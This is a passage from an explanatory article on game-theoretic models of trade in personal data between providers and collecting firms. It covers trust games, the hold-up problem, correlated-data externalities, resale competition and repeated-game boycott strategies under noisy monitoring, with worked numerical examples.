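# Repeated games between people who supply personal data and the firms that collect it

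## The exchange of personal data as a game

People give companies personal data in return for money, discounts or services, and the companies then decide what else to do with the data. Economists and computer scientists study this exchange with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The simplest models have two players, a provider who supplies the data and a collector, the firm or platform that receives it. The provider may be an individual or a data broker who has gathered records from many people. *Privacy-aware Data Trading* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses "she" for the provider and "he" for the collector to distinguish them.

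A market-research panel pays its members in cash or vouchers, and a supermarket gives discounts to customers who let it record their purchases. More often, people get a service in return for their data. *Privacy Decision-Making in the Digital Era* (Anastasopoulou, Kokolakis and Andriotis, 2017) lists search engines, social networks and free cloud storage, and points out that users do not always notice that they are trading anything. In the example in *Using Game Theory to Analyze Risk to Privacy* (Rajbhandari and Snekkenes, 2011), a reader tells an online bookstore her tastes and gets recommendations that save her time. The bookstore gets extra sales from the recommendations, but it could also profit by passing her tastes on to marketers, against its own privacy policy.

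Neither side can easily check on the other. The bookstore cannot tell at first whether her details are genuine. She has little chance of learning whether the store has passed them on, or to whom, and a collector who leaks data can take steps to hide that he was the source. Such sharing is sometimes discovered, as in the case of the dating app Grindr, which Wang and colleagues cite. In 2018 the Norwegian organisation SINTEF reported that the app had been giving its users' HIV status to two other companies.

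The provider moves first. She can share accurate data, degrade them by adding noise or leaving things out, or withhold them. The collector then either protects what he has received or resells it. "Resale" here means any transfer to a third party against the provider's interest, whether or not the third party pays.

### A single exchange, solved backwards

In one period, the provider gains b from sharing data and loses h if the collector resells them. The collector gains v from having the data and an extra g from reselling them. As an illustration, let b = 3, h = 4, v = 5 and g = 2, which are invented numbers with no particular unit.

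| Provider | Collector | Provider's payoff | Collector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Protects | b = 3 | v = 5 |
| Shares | Resells | b − h = −1 | v + g = 7 |
| Withholds | Has no move | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working towards the first. If the provider has shared her data, the collector gets 5 by protecting them or 7 by reselling them, so he resells. The provider can predict this. She would get −1 by sharing and 0 by withholding, so she withholds. Both end up with 0, although an honest exchange would have given her 3 and him 5. A promise from the collector does not help, because it does not change his payoffs once he has the data.

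For the result to hold, the firm must gain from resale (g > 0), and resale must hurt the provider by more than she gains from sharing (h > b). If h were 2 instead of 4, she would still have a net gain of 1 after a resale, so she would share even if she expected one. People's continued use of a service therefore does not prove that they trust it.

Adding noise to the data makes sharing with a collector who resells worthwhile only if the remaining benefit is larger than the remaining damage. Suppose noise halves every payoff. Sharing then yields (1.5, 2.5) if the collector protects the data and (−0.5, 3.5) if he resells them. He still resells, and the supplier still loses, though less than before. If she could instead keep 2 of her 3 units of benefit while reducing the damage from 4 to 1, she would gain 1 even when the collector resells.

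A higher payment could also preserve some of the gains from trade. If the collector paid the provider an extra 1.5, she would accept even if she expected a resale, and the payoffs would be 0.5 for her and 5.5 for him. But their combined payoff would be 6 instead of 8, because resale lowers hers by 4 and raises his by only 2. Free services usually have no price to raise.

Economists call this kind of failure the hold-up problem. In the classic case, which Nguyen and Tan describe in *Profiling and Holdup Risk*, one party has to make a costly investment before dealing with a partner who has bargaining power. Once she has invested, the partner can impose a worse price on her, and the fear of this discourages the investment. With personal data, the investment is disclosure. The provider cannot take back what the collector has already copied, and the collector can exploit this by reselling the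 data instead of imposing a worse price. The collector suffers from this too. Yao argues in *Reputation for Privacy* that firms could benefit from committing not to sell consumer data, but that the hold-up problem prevents them from doing so in a static setting, where today's conduct has no consequences tomorrow. CUHK Business School's *Tech rivalry erodes your privacy*, an article about Yao's work, uses the term a little more loosely, for two parties who hesitate to cooperate because each fears the other's opportunism, whereas in the numerical example only the provider has anything to fear.

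### Trust game or prisoner's dilemma

A game with this structure is called a trust game. The economist David Kreps introduced it in 1990 with a buyer who decides whether to trust a seller. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) give the payoffs to buyer and seller as (0, 0) if the buyer does not trust the seller, (1, 1) if the seller honours the buyer's trust and (−1, 2) if the seller abuses it. The numbers are smaller than in the data example, but each player ranks the three outcomes the same way in both games.

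In the trust game, only one player can gain by cheating a partner who behaves well, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma both can. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, compares the two. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners get 5 each if both stay silent and 0 each if they blame each other. If only one blames the other, he gets 10 and the silent one gets −5, so each does better by blaming, whatever the other does. Rasmusen then describes what he calls a one-sided prisoner's dilemma, in which a seller chooses the quality of a product and a consumer buys or boycotts it. The seller can still make 10 instead of 5 by cheating a trusting customer. The consumer gets 5 from buying from an honest seller and 0 from staying away, so she would stay away only to protect herself from being cheated.

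The provider of personal data is in the same position as the consumer. If the collector is honest, she earns 3 by sharing and nothing by withholding, so she only needs to be assured of the collector's honesty. Only the collector has to be restrained from acting dishonestly.

Some papers model data trade as a prisoner's dilemma partly because a provider can cheat too. Suppose a website demands personal details before it will release a document, and a visitor types in false ones. She still gets the full benefit of 3 and avoids a loss of privacy worth, say, 1. Cheating an honest collector therefore gives her a payoff of 4, so both sides are tempted to cheat. A provider's incentive to lie depends largely on whether false data makes the service worse. If a reader trusts the bookstore, she has good reason to be truthful about her tastes because lying gets her useless recommendations, but someone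 who sells her data for a flat fee per record has no such reason.

The prisoner's dilemma is also attractive as a model because so many results about it already exist. Wang and colleagues label the players' choices "cooperate" and "defect" and adapt strategies from that literature. Under their assumptions, however, the provider does better with original data than with noisy data when the collector is honest, so their game is not a true prisoner's dilemma. The choice of model may not matter much for questions of enforcement, since Rasmusen notes that devices that produce cooperation in the one-sided game usually also do so in the two-sided game.

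Rajbhandari and Snekkenes depart from the trust game in another way, by having a reader and a bookstore choose simultaneously. The reader can give genuine or fake information but cannot decline to take part. They assume payoffs in hours saved or lost. With genuine information, the reader and the store each get 1 if the store keeps to its policy, but if it sells the information, the reader gets 0 and the store 1.5. With fake information, the reader gets about 0.1 either way, while the store loses 0.01 if it keeps to its policy and 0.21 if it tries to sell. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the store prefers to sell if the reader is truthful, the reader prefers to lie if the store sells, and the store prefers not to sell if the reader lies. In the solution, the reader tells the truth with probability 0.29 and the store tries to sell her information with probability 0.91. On average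 she gains 0.09 hours and the store 0.28, whereas each would gain a full hour from honest dealing. Evidently, the order of moves does not explain why a single exchange goes wrong.

### The vocabulary of repeated play

Most providers deal with the same collector many times. In a repeated game, the same players play period after period, with some record of what happened earlier. *Enabling Data Exchange in Interactive State Estimation under Privacy Constraints* (2014) distinguishes actions from strategies, which is hardly necessary in a single game. An action is a choice at one moment, such as sharing today. A strategy is a plan for the whole game, such as "share until I see signs of a resale, then withhold for a year". Withholding data for a period in response to a warning sign is called a boycott.

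A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. In the only equilibrium of the single exchange, the provider withholds her data because the collector would resell it. Repeated games need a stricter test because players can make threats. For example, a provider may threaten to close her account permanently after a resale. If she would not actually do so, the threat is empty and a clear-headed collector will ignore it. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats by requiring that the strategies still form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that nobody expects to occur. The provider's threat passes this test if both sides expect the collector to resell at every opportunity after the first resale, because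 she then gets 0 per period by leaving and −1 by staying.

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player puts on the next period relative to this one. It combines impatience with the chance that the relationship survives. If a player values a payoff next month at 95% of the same payoff today, and there is a 10% chance each month that the provider leaves or the firm closes, then δ = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A payoff of x in every period, starting now, is worth

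x + δx + δ²x + … = x / (1 − δ).

The collector's 5 per period is thus worth 50 to him if δ = 0.9 but only 10 if δ = 0.5. The prospect of losing these sums may deter him from reselling the data for a one-off gain of 2, provided that a resale is likely enough to be discovered. Rasmusen explains that a constant chance of the game stopping has the same effect as a lower discount factor, whereas a last period known in advance would make the backward reasoning apply again.

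Monitoring is what players can observe of each other's actions. It is perfect if they see everything and imperfect if they see only noisy signs. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) gives the example of customers' experiences or ratings, which only roughly reflect a seller's effort. Imperfect monitoring is public when all players see the same sign, such as a newspaper report of a leak. It is private when each sees only her own, such as a burst of spam in her inbox. *Privacy Protection, Security, and Consumer Retention* (Jullien, Lefouili and Riordan, 2020) studies a free website that charges third parties for targeted access to its visitors. The visitors cannot see how carefully the site chooses those third parties, and each judges the site by her own experience. Private signs make a joint boycott harder to organise, since one data provider may have seen a warning that the others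 missed.

Commitment is the power to bind oneself in advance. If the collector in the example could make resale impossible before the provider chose, she would share and he would earn 5 instead of 0. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a seller wants to know which buyers are willing to pay more. If the seller can commit, he chooses with some probability to ignore the signals he could track, and buyers then have no reason to disguise themselves.

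Few collectors can bind themselves completely, so they usually rely on reputation, which is what providers believe about a collector's future conduct based on his past conduct. Rasmusen distinguishes two models of reputation. In one, the firm could cheat but doesn't because it would lose business. In the other, the firm is of a type that would not cheat even if it would lose nothing by cheating, and customers gradually learn this. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) treats reputation as a self-enforcing convention and finds that it can let a data broker earn nearly as much as he would with full commitment. That convention concerns the broker's future offers to the firm that buys his data, so it does not by itself benefit the people the data describe.

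### Where the models come from

Much of the research on consumers and firms comes from the economics of privacy, including work by Yao and by Jullien and colleagues. The methods for analyzing threats and future rewards come from the general theory of repeated games, which economists applied to product quality long before data. In a model that Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler published in 1981, and that Rasmusen recasts as a game, customers never return to a firm that has sold them a bad product. Many later privacy models have the same core, with the resale of personal data in place of the bad product.

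Computer scientists came to the subject through data markets, and have often focused more on prices and contract terms than on broken promises. In *Share*, Bi, Liu and colleagues model trading as a three-stage game. In *A Negotiation Game*, by Karimi Adl, Barker and Denzinger, a third party makes an offer to a collector, the collector publishes a privacy policy and may add a cash incentive, and members of the public then decide whether to opt in. Their solution gives the price per record, the level of detail and how long the collector keeps the data. But they assume the collector has already earned the public's trust, so the hold-up problem does not arise. Wang and colleagues reject that assumption because collectors are not always trustworthy, and look for strategies that providers themselves can use to make it in the collector's interest to be honest.

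## Why people share or withhold data in a single exchange

A provider shares her data if what she gets in return covers two losses. She suffers a direct privacy loss, k, because the collector himself now knows something about her. She also expects some harm from resale, equal to the loss h multiplied by q, the probability she gives to a resale. The lowest payment she will accept, in money or in services, is therefore

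k + qh.

Suppose a bookstore's recommendations are worth 4 to a reader and her direct loss from sharing her data is 1, which leaves the net gain of b = 3 from the earlier example. Since h = 4, she needs 1 in return for her data if she trusts the store completely, 3 if she thinks a resale is as likely as not, and 5 if she is sure of it. The recommendations are enough for her as long as q is at most 3/4. In a single exchange, however, she has no reason to put q below 1 because of the hold-up problem, so she either withholds her data or asks for 1 more on top of the recommendations.

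A consumer may not know in advance whether a firm's use of her data will help or harm her. Argenziano and Bonatti (2023), in *Data Markets with Privacy-Conscious Consumers*, study a consumer who knows that a second firm will see what she bought from the first. If the second firm uses the record only to set a personal price, a large purchase raises the price she will face later, so she buys less. In their model, her purchases then respond only half as strongly to her tastes. If the second firm uses the record to improve quality for keen customers, she buys more. She also buys more if the second firm's terms are equally likely to get better or worse by the same amount, because she will buy more units when the terms are good. When she buys less, the first firm sometimes loses more than the record is worth to the second, and the first firm would then do better to promise privacy.

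### A good that can be sold many times

A collector who resells data keeps his copy, unlike someone who sells a bicycle, and can sell it again. Economists call such goods non-rival. In the running example, a second buyer who also paid 2 would raise the collector's total from 7 to 9.

The broker's costs do not restrain him either. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* points out that a broker who already holds a set of consumer profiles can add more of them to a dataset at no cost, and that the buyer can discard any she cannot use. Many different datasets are therefore equally good for the same buyer. For ordinary goods that vary in quality, the cost of quality helps determine what the seller offers and at what price. The broker has no such cost, so two brokers with identical data and customers can persistently charge different prices.

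The provider can copy her data too, and sell them to several collectors. In the models of resale, this ability can weaken her position, even though it looks like an advantage. Her position is weaker still if other people's data already reveal much of what she has to sell.

### When other people's data give her away

Suppose two people each value their privacy at 10, and each person's data reveal 60 per cent as much about the other as the other's own data would. If the first shares, the second has already lost 6. She would lose only the remaining 4 by sharing her own data, so she accepts a payment of 4. The first person reasons the same way, so the collector pays a total of 8 for data whose disclosure makes the two of them lose privacy they value at 20.

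If the data are worth 12 to the collector, he makes a profit of 4, while each person ends up with 4 − 10 = −6. Together, the three lose 8. The trade benefits the group only if the data are worth more than 20, but the collector profits whenever they are worth more than 8. He pays less for both people's data than he would for one person's, because someone who expected to be the only one sharing would ask for 10.

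These figures are illustrative and depend on what each person expects the other to do. At a price of 4, both could also refuse, since neither would accept 4 if she expected the other to refuse. The collector can prevent this by offering 4 to one person and 10 to the other, who will then share regardless of what the first does. That costs 14, which is too much if the data are worth only 12.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, work out the general case, and assume that users settle on the equilibrium that suits the platform best. Each user has a trait that the platform wants to predict, and her data are a noisy reading of it. The traits follow a joint normal distribution, so they may be correlated. "Leaked information" about a user is the fall in the platform's mean squared error when it predicts her trait. If user i loses vᵢ per unit of leaked information, the platform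 has to pay her

pᵢ = vᵢ × (leak about her if she shares − leak about her if she does not).

Suppose two users have traits of variance 1, and v = 1. If only one shares, her data leak 1/2 and the platform pays her 1/2. Now suppose the traits are perfectly correlated and both users share. The other user's data already leak 1/2 about her, and her own data raise the leak only to 2/3, so the platform pays her 1/6. It pays the two users 1/3 in total.

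The platform gains 1 per unit of leaked information, so trade creates value when it leaks information about people with v below 1 and destroys value when v is above 1. Yet in the perfectly correlated case, the platform keeps buying until v reaches 4. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the market is efficient if everyone with v above 1 has data unrelated to anyone else's. It is inefficient if the data of someone with v above 1 is correlated with that of people who care less about privacy, and she values her privacy highly enough. Those people sell regardless, which harms her even if she refuses to sell, and she may sell too because she has so little privacy left to protect.

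Closing the market can then be an improvement. In one of the paper's examples, two communities have ten people each, and the correlation between any two members of the same community is 1/20. Everyone in the first has v = 0.9. If everyone in the second has v = 3.5, the paper's condition implies that a correlation of 0.1 across the communities is enough for the losses to outweigh the gains. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Much of the problem arises because users decide separately. If the two people in the first example could bargain as a pair, they would ask for 20 and the collector would refuse.

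In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) conclude that there can be too little data trade as well as too much, because consumers can learn from each other's data. In their model, a monopolist intermediary buys information about people's tastes and sells it to a producer who sets prices. It can also share the information with the consumers, who know their own tastes only imperfectly. The intermediary pays each consumer only for the difference that her own data make to her. If many people have similar tastes and already know them precisely, data trade is profitable for the intermediary but harmful overall. If tastes are unrelated but people make similar mistakes about them, pooling the data would help consumers correct those mistakes, but the intermediary may be unable to profit from it.

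They also find that, when consumers start out alike, the intermediary removes their identities if and only if identifying them would reduce total surplus. The producer can then adjust his price to the market but not to each person. As the number of consumers grows, each consumer's anonymous data contributes less, and her payment shrinks too. If the earlier illustration had a hundred people, and any ninety-nine of them revealed 95 per cent of what the remaining person had to hide, each would accept 0.5. The collector would pay 50 in total, while the hundred people would lose 1,000.

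A low price for data is thus poor evidence that people care little about privacy. Consent also offers limited protection, because one person's data can reveal something about another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that rules on consent to collection do not reach this harm, since the person sharing the data has validly agreed to do so. The remedies it lists restrict inference instead, for example by forbidding certain uses or adding enough noise to limit what anyone can learn about an individual.

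One person's disclosure can also help other people. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, considers a retailer who passes customer information to an insurer. A policy is worth 3 to some customers and 1 to others. The insurer charges a customer 3 if he thinks the chance that she is a high-value customer is above 1/3, and 1 otherwise. Information about one customer changes his estimates for others who resemble her. If his estimate for one of them rises from 0.30 to 0.35, her price rises from 1 to 3, and if it falls from 0.35 to 0.30, her price drops from 3 to 1. Sun proposes letting each customer veto the use of another person's record in setting her own price, so that she can block harmful uses and allow helpful ones. The externality depends on the insurer's market power and disappears under perfect competition, where beliefs about a customer do not affect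 her price.

### Who gains from the resale market

The models of data externalities mostly concern the price at which a collector acquires data. The collector's offer to the provider also depends on what it can earn by reselling the data. Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) model a user, several platforms and a buyer, such as an advertiser, in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*. The platforms first decide whether to enter the market and how much noise to add to the data before selling them. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer decides which platforms' data to buy.

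In a small example computed from their formulas, the user gains 1/2 from each platform's service and loses 2 for every unit of information that reaches the buyer, who values each unit at 1. With a single platform, the platform adds just enough noise to let 1/4 of a unit through. Her privacy loss is 1/2, which cancels her gain from the service, and the buyer pays 1/4, the full value of the information to him. With two platforms, her gain from the services rises to 1, but the platforms add less noise and 1/2 a unit gets through, so her loss is also 1. Either platform's data alone would give the buyer 1/3 of a unit, so the other's data adds only 1/6, which is the most either platform can charge. He pays 1/3 in total for information worth 1/2, so he does better than with a single platform.

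Competition therefore helps the buyer but leaves the user with no gain, and Fallah and colleagues find the same result with more platforms when the user cares enough about privacy. The result depends on the platforms moving first, because they set their noise levels so that she is just willing to join. It also depends on the platforms' data being substitutes, since the buyer would not get the same discount if one platform's data made another's more useful.

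A ban on resale is best for the user if every platform can cover its costs from the service alone. If some platforms depend on selling data, a ban drives them out and she loses their services. In that case, if the buyer values the data highly enough, she is better off with a rule requiring a minimum amount of noise in the data. She is better off still if the ban applies only to the self-supporting platforms and the noise requirement applies to the rest.

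Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* explains why rival collectors may not bid up the price of data. Suppose, again for illustration, that a downstream firm would pay 12 for a person's data and that its use of the data would do her harm worth 4. If she could sell the data to only one collector, as with a bicycle, competing bids would drive her payment up to 12. But she can sell the same data twice. If one collector offers 4 and another also offers a positive amount, she accepts both offers, because the firm's use of the data harms her only once. The two collectors then hold identical copies and undercut each other until the resale price falls to zero. The second collector foresees this and makes no attractive offer, so the first pays her 4 and keeps a profit of 8, as a monopolist would.

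Competition between collectors does help the consumer when the firm's use of her data benefits her. A monopolist collector would charge her a fee for passing the data on, but competition removes the fee because she needs to pay only one collector. Ichihashi's argument assumes that collectors know what data their rivals hold and cannot pay for exclusivity. If exclusive contracts were enforceable, the data would be like a bicycle, which only one buyer can have, and the consumer would receive the full surplus.

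Concentration among collectors also matters if each further disclosure hurts more than the last. Suppose a person loses 1 by revealing either her location or her purchases alone, but 4 by revealing both. Two collectors who each want one of these must pay her 3 apiece, because each item adds 3 to her loss once she has revealed the other. A single collector can buy both for 4. The externality between people works in the opposite direction, since earlier disclosures make the next one cheaper.

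In *Privacy for Sale* (2026), Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp connect the price of privacy to the price of the product that generates the data. In their model, a monopolist sells a product to a consumer and may sell the record of the purchase to a third party, who decides how intensively to use it. The paper compares three regimes. Under "data anarchy", the seller cannot make a binding promise to withhold a record, so he sells every one. Under a ban on selling records, he sells none. In a "data market", the law enforces his promises, so he can offer a private version of the product alongside a cheaper one that lets him sell the record.

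Whether buyers gain or lose when a seller starts selling their data depends on the "privacy beta", which is positive if the people who value the product most are hurt most by the use of their data, and negative if they are hurt least. Suppose the least eager buyer values the product at 50 and would lose 5 from the resale of her data. To keep her as a customer, the seller has to cut the price from 50 to 45. A more eager buyer gets the same discount of 5. If she loses 8 from resale, she is worse off by 3, and if she loses 2, she is better off by 3. More data use can therefore benefit consumers who dislike it, as long as the price falls far enough.

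The seller also changes how many people he serves, because each additional customer gives him another record to sell. With both effects included, Dworczak and colleagues get the following rankings for consumers.

| Comparison | Positive privacy beta | Negative privacy beta |
|---|---|---|
| Data market or anarchy | No one is worse off with the market, if beta is small | Those who value the product less prefer the market, and those who value it most prefer anarchy |
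| Data market or ban | Those who value the product less prefer the market, and those who value it most prefer the ban | No one is worse off with the market |

Comparing prices can settle the two divided cases. With a positive beta, the market is at least as good as a ban for everyone if its private version costs no more than the product would under the ban. With a negative beta, the market is at least as good as anarchy for everyone if its cheapest version costs no more than the cheapest one under anarchy. The strongest assumption behind these rankings is that a single characteristic determines how much a consumer values the product, how much she minds the use of her data and how much her record is worth to others. The model therefore excludes shoppers who love the product and are unusually private for unrelated reasons.

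Gu (2026), in *Data Trade and Consumer Privacy*, is more sceptical of bans. In Gu's model, a music service learns its users' tastes and can sell this data to a headphone maker. Banning the sale does not raise total welfare and may reduce it, because the maker then charges everyone the same price, which some people will not pay. Capping the music service's share of the data revenue protects privacy without reducing anyone's surplus. Gu's result on bans does not contradict the finding of Fallah and colleagues that a ban can be best for users, because total welfare includes the profits the headphone maker earns by using the data to charge people as much as they will pay.

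### Promises that the models take as kept

In most of these models, a collector who announces privacy terms keeps to them. The platforms in the three-layer market add the noise they promised. Sun's retailer commits in advance to a rule for sharing information, and Gu's music service commits to a contract that includes its privacy policy. The exception is data anarchy, where the seller cannot promise to withhold anything, but he deceives no one because every customer knows he will sell her record and considers this when deciding whether to buy.

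The single-platform case shows why this assumption matters. The platform promised to add enough noise to limit the buyer's information to 1/4 of a unit. Suppose it secretly leaves the noise out after the user has joined, and the buyer can tell how accurate the data are. The buyer then gets 1/2 a unit of information and pays 1/2 instead of 1/4. The user's privacy loss doubles from 1/2 to 1, which is more than the 1/2 the service is worth to her. If she foresees this, she will not join, and the platform will lose both the sale to the buyer and its own gain from serving her.

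## Detecting a resale and punishing it

If the user in that example deals with the platform every month, she can leave when it breaks its promise. The platform then has to weigh the gain from one breach against what it would have earned from her later. In the running example, whose payoffs are illustrative, the collector earns v = 5 per period from data he protects and an extra g = 2 from a resale. Suppose the provider shares her data until she sees a sign of a resale, then stops permanently.

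### When a permanent boycott is enough

Suppose first that the provider notices every resale before the next period begins. An honest collector's income is worth v/(1 − δ), while one who resells gets v + g once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if

v / (1 − δ) ≥ v + g, which means δ ≥ g / (g + v).

With the example's payoffs, δ has to be at least 2/7, or about 0.29. If the only reason to discount the future is that the relationship may end, this corresponds to an expected length of 1.4 periods. The provider's gain b and loss h do not appear in the condition, so how much a resale harms her does not affect how easy it is to deter.

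Now suppose she notices a resale with probability d and otherwise never finds out. A resale still brings the collector g at once, but it costs him his later income, worth δv/(1 − δ), only with probability d. The boycott deters him if

g ≤ dδv / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ g / (g + dv).

If the person supplying the data notices one resale in ten, δ has to be at least 0.80, which corresponds to an expected five periods. If she notices one in fifty, δ has to be at least 0.95, or an expected 21 periods.

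Late discovery has a similar effect. Suppose every resale is discovered, but only after twelve periods. The collector can then resell in all twelve, and the boycott deters him only if δ¹² is at least g/(g + v). The lowest δ that deters him therefore rises from 0.29 to 0.90.

### False alarms

A burst of spam may follow a resale, but it may also come from someone who guessed the provider's address. Let f be the probability that she sees the warning sign in a period when the collector did not resell. If she boycotts permanently after any sign, an honest collector keeps her custom from one period to the next with probability 1 − f. The value of the relationship to him, W, therefore satisfies

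W = v + δ(1 − f)W, so W = v / (1 − δ(1 − f)).

A resale raises the chance of a boycott from f to d, which costs him δ(d − f)W. Setting this against the gain g gives the new condition:

δ ≥ g / ((d − f)v + g(1 − f)).

With d = 0.3 and f = 0.05, the lowest sufficient δ is 0.63, compared with 0.57 without false alarms.

The right-hand side is below 1 only if (d − f)v is greater than fg, or equivalently if

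d/f > 1 + g/v.

In the example, a warning sign can deter resale only if it is more than 1.4 times as likely after a resale as without one. Suppose spam arrives in 10% of months without a resale and 12% of months with one. A collector with δ = 1, the most patient possible, expects honest dealing to last ten months before a false alarm ends it, and to bring him 50 in total. A resale earns him 2 and raises the chance of losing that 50 by two percentage points, an expected loss of 1. He therefore resells, and so would any less patient collector.

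### Why a shorter boycott does better

False alarms also make a permanent boycott wasteful even when it deters resale. With d = 0.3, f = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the collector does not resell, but he still loses the provider after twenty periods on average. W is then 34.5. His average payoff, the steady income per period that is worth the same as W, is (1 − δ)W, or about 3.4 instead of 5.

The punishment only has to cancel the gain from a resale. Let B be the amount by which a warning sign lowers the value of the collector's future, measured from the start of the next period. Then W = v + δ(W − fB), and deterrence requires δ(d − f)B ≥ g. The smallest sufficient punishment has δB = g/(d − f). Substituting this gives an average payoff of

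(1 − δ)W = v − fg/(d − f) = v − g / (d/f − 1).

This is the best the collector can do if he never resells and boycotts are the only punishment. With a likelihood ratio of 6, he gets 5 − 2/5 = 4.6. At δ = 0.9, W is then 46 and B is 8.9. He loses 46 × (1 − 0.9²) = 8.7 from a two-period boycott, which is slightly less than B, so the provider needs to add a 4% chance of a third period.

| Response to a warning sign | Collector's average payoff | Provider's average payoff |
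|---|---|---|
| Permanent boycott | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Boycott of three periods | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Two periods, with a 4% chance of a third | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Permanent boycott with probability 19%, otherwise none | 4.6 | 2.8 |

If a permanent boycott would not deter a collector, a shorter one will not either, because B can be at most W, and setting B = W gives the same conditions on δ and d/f. Greater patience makes a slightly shorter boycott sufficient, but it does not raise the 4.6, because false alarms still reduce the collector's payoff by 0.4 per period. Only a more informative sign or a smaller temptation reduces that loss.

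### What the theory of cartels adds

Economists first worked out such punishments for cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that agree to restrict output but see only the market price, not demand. The price falls if one of them overproduces, but also if demand is weak. In equilibrium, the firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a threshold, and return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods when it drops below (summarised in Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009, *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*). Price wars therefore sometimes break out even though nobody has cheated, just as an honest collector faces an occasional boycott.

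The field evidence only partly fits this account. Much of it concerns the Joint Executive Committee, a railroad cartel of the 1880s. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, a 1994 study by Ellison identified several events that set off the cartel's price wars, but the estimated punishments were too weak to deter cheating. Ellison also found evidence of secret price cuts, which should not occur in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

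Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, calculated the best threshold and punishment length. Even with both at their best values, a cartel should generally produce more than the quantity that would maximise its joint profit in a single period, which means settling for less than full cooperation. Greater uncertainty about demand never lowers the best quantity. A provider could similarly leave out a detail that is useful mainly to outside buyers. If this reduced g from 2 to 1 and v only from 5 to 4.9, false alarms would reduce the collector's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.4, leaving him with 4.7 rather than 4.6.

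In 1990, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti proved that players in equilibria of this kind can reach the highest equilibrium payoff without punishments of intermediate severity. After each sign, they either carry on as before or switch to the worst equilibrium available. In the last row of the table, for example, a 19% chance of a permanent boycott does as well as a certain boycott of about two periods.

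The choice between harsh and mild punishment matters more when some signs are stronger than others. The study notes *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (2010) quote Pearce's explanation that milder punishment after a wider range of signs generally wastes more, because the extra signs are worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. Suppose the provider sees two kinds of warning. Spam to an address that she gave only to this collector appears with probability 0.1 after a resale and 0.005 otherwise, while ordinary spam appears with probabilities 0.2 and 0.045. If she reacts to both, the likelihood ratio is again 6 and the collector gets 4.6. She does best to ignore ordinary spam, which raises the ratio to 20 and gives the collector 4.9, although each boycott then has to last just over six periods.

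### Punishment that does not destroy value

Boycotts hurt both sides. The folk theorems show that patient players can, in principle, avoid most of this harm. If the players discount the future little enough, any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold them to. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the standard version for games with perfect monitoring. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends it to players who see only a noisy public signal of one another's actions.

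Their central condition is that public outcomes must help to show who deviated, so for any two players, no deviation by one may produce the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. The data game meets this condition, because everyone can see when the provider withholds her data, while a resale only makes a warning more likely. *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), a set of study notes, gives a simpler version of the theorem, which covers all payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the single exchange. Here, that equilibrium gives both sides 0, so a sufficiently patient pair can get as close as they like to payoffs of 3 for the provider and 5 for the collector.

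To do so, they have to replace boycotts with punishments that move value from one player to the other. Suppose the collector pays the provider 8.9 in the period after a warning sign, and she boycotts him permanently if he refuses. At δ = 0.9, the payment deters him from reselling just as well as the short boycott did. He will pay, because the relationship is worth 46 to him. His average payoff is still 4.6, but the 0.4 he loses now goes to the provider, who gets 3.4. If she lowered her regular price by 0.4, she would get exactly 3 and he would get exactly 5. If they can't use payments, the collector could earn the right to an occasional resale by keeping a clean record, and lose it after a warning sign.

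### Faster information can make matters worse

With perfect detection, the sooner the provider learns of a resale, the better. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, show that this need not hold when the signs are noisy. Under perfect monitoring, a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and faster reporting of accumulated information all have the same effect. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less possible when the interest rate is already low.

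A delay can help, as a small change to the running example shows. Let δ = 0.99, and suppose that both players learn of any warning signs only at the end of every second period. The provider boycotts only if both periods produced a sign. This happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if the collector is honest, and a single resale raises the probability to 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The ratio is still 6, but the same expected loss from false alarms is now spread over two periods, so the collector's average payoff rises from 4.6 to 4.8.

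Each boycott has to last about 41 periods to make up for its rarity, which is why the scheme needs such patient players. The collector also must not see the first period's sign before he decides what to do in the second, because after a quiet first period he could resell without risk.

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested a related idea in the laboratory. Participants repeatedly chose output levels and saw noisy prices, and the experimenters varied how long participants had to wait before changing output. Reacting quickly should help collusion because a cheat has less time to profit, but it should also harm collusion because participants may punish each other on too little evidence. With imperfect monitoring, the usual advantage of quick reactions disappeared.

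### Whether the provider would carry out the threat

The provider loses 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 by boycotting for two periods. In equilibrium the collector never resells, so the provider can work out that every warning is a false alarm. It may seem odd that she would accept this loss to punish a collector she believes is innocent.

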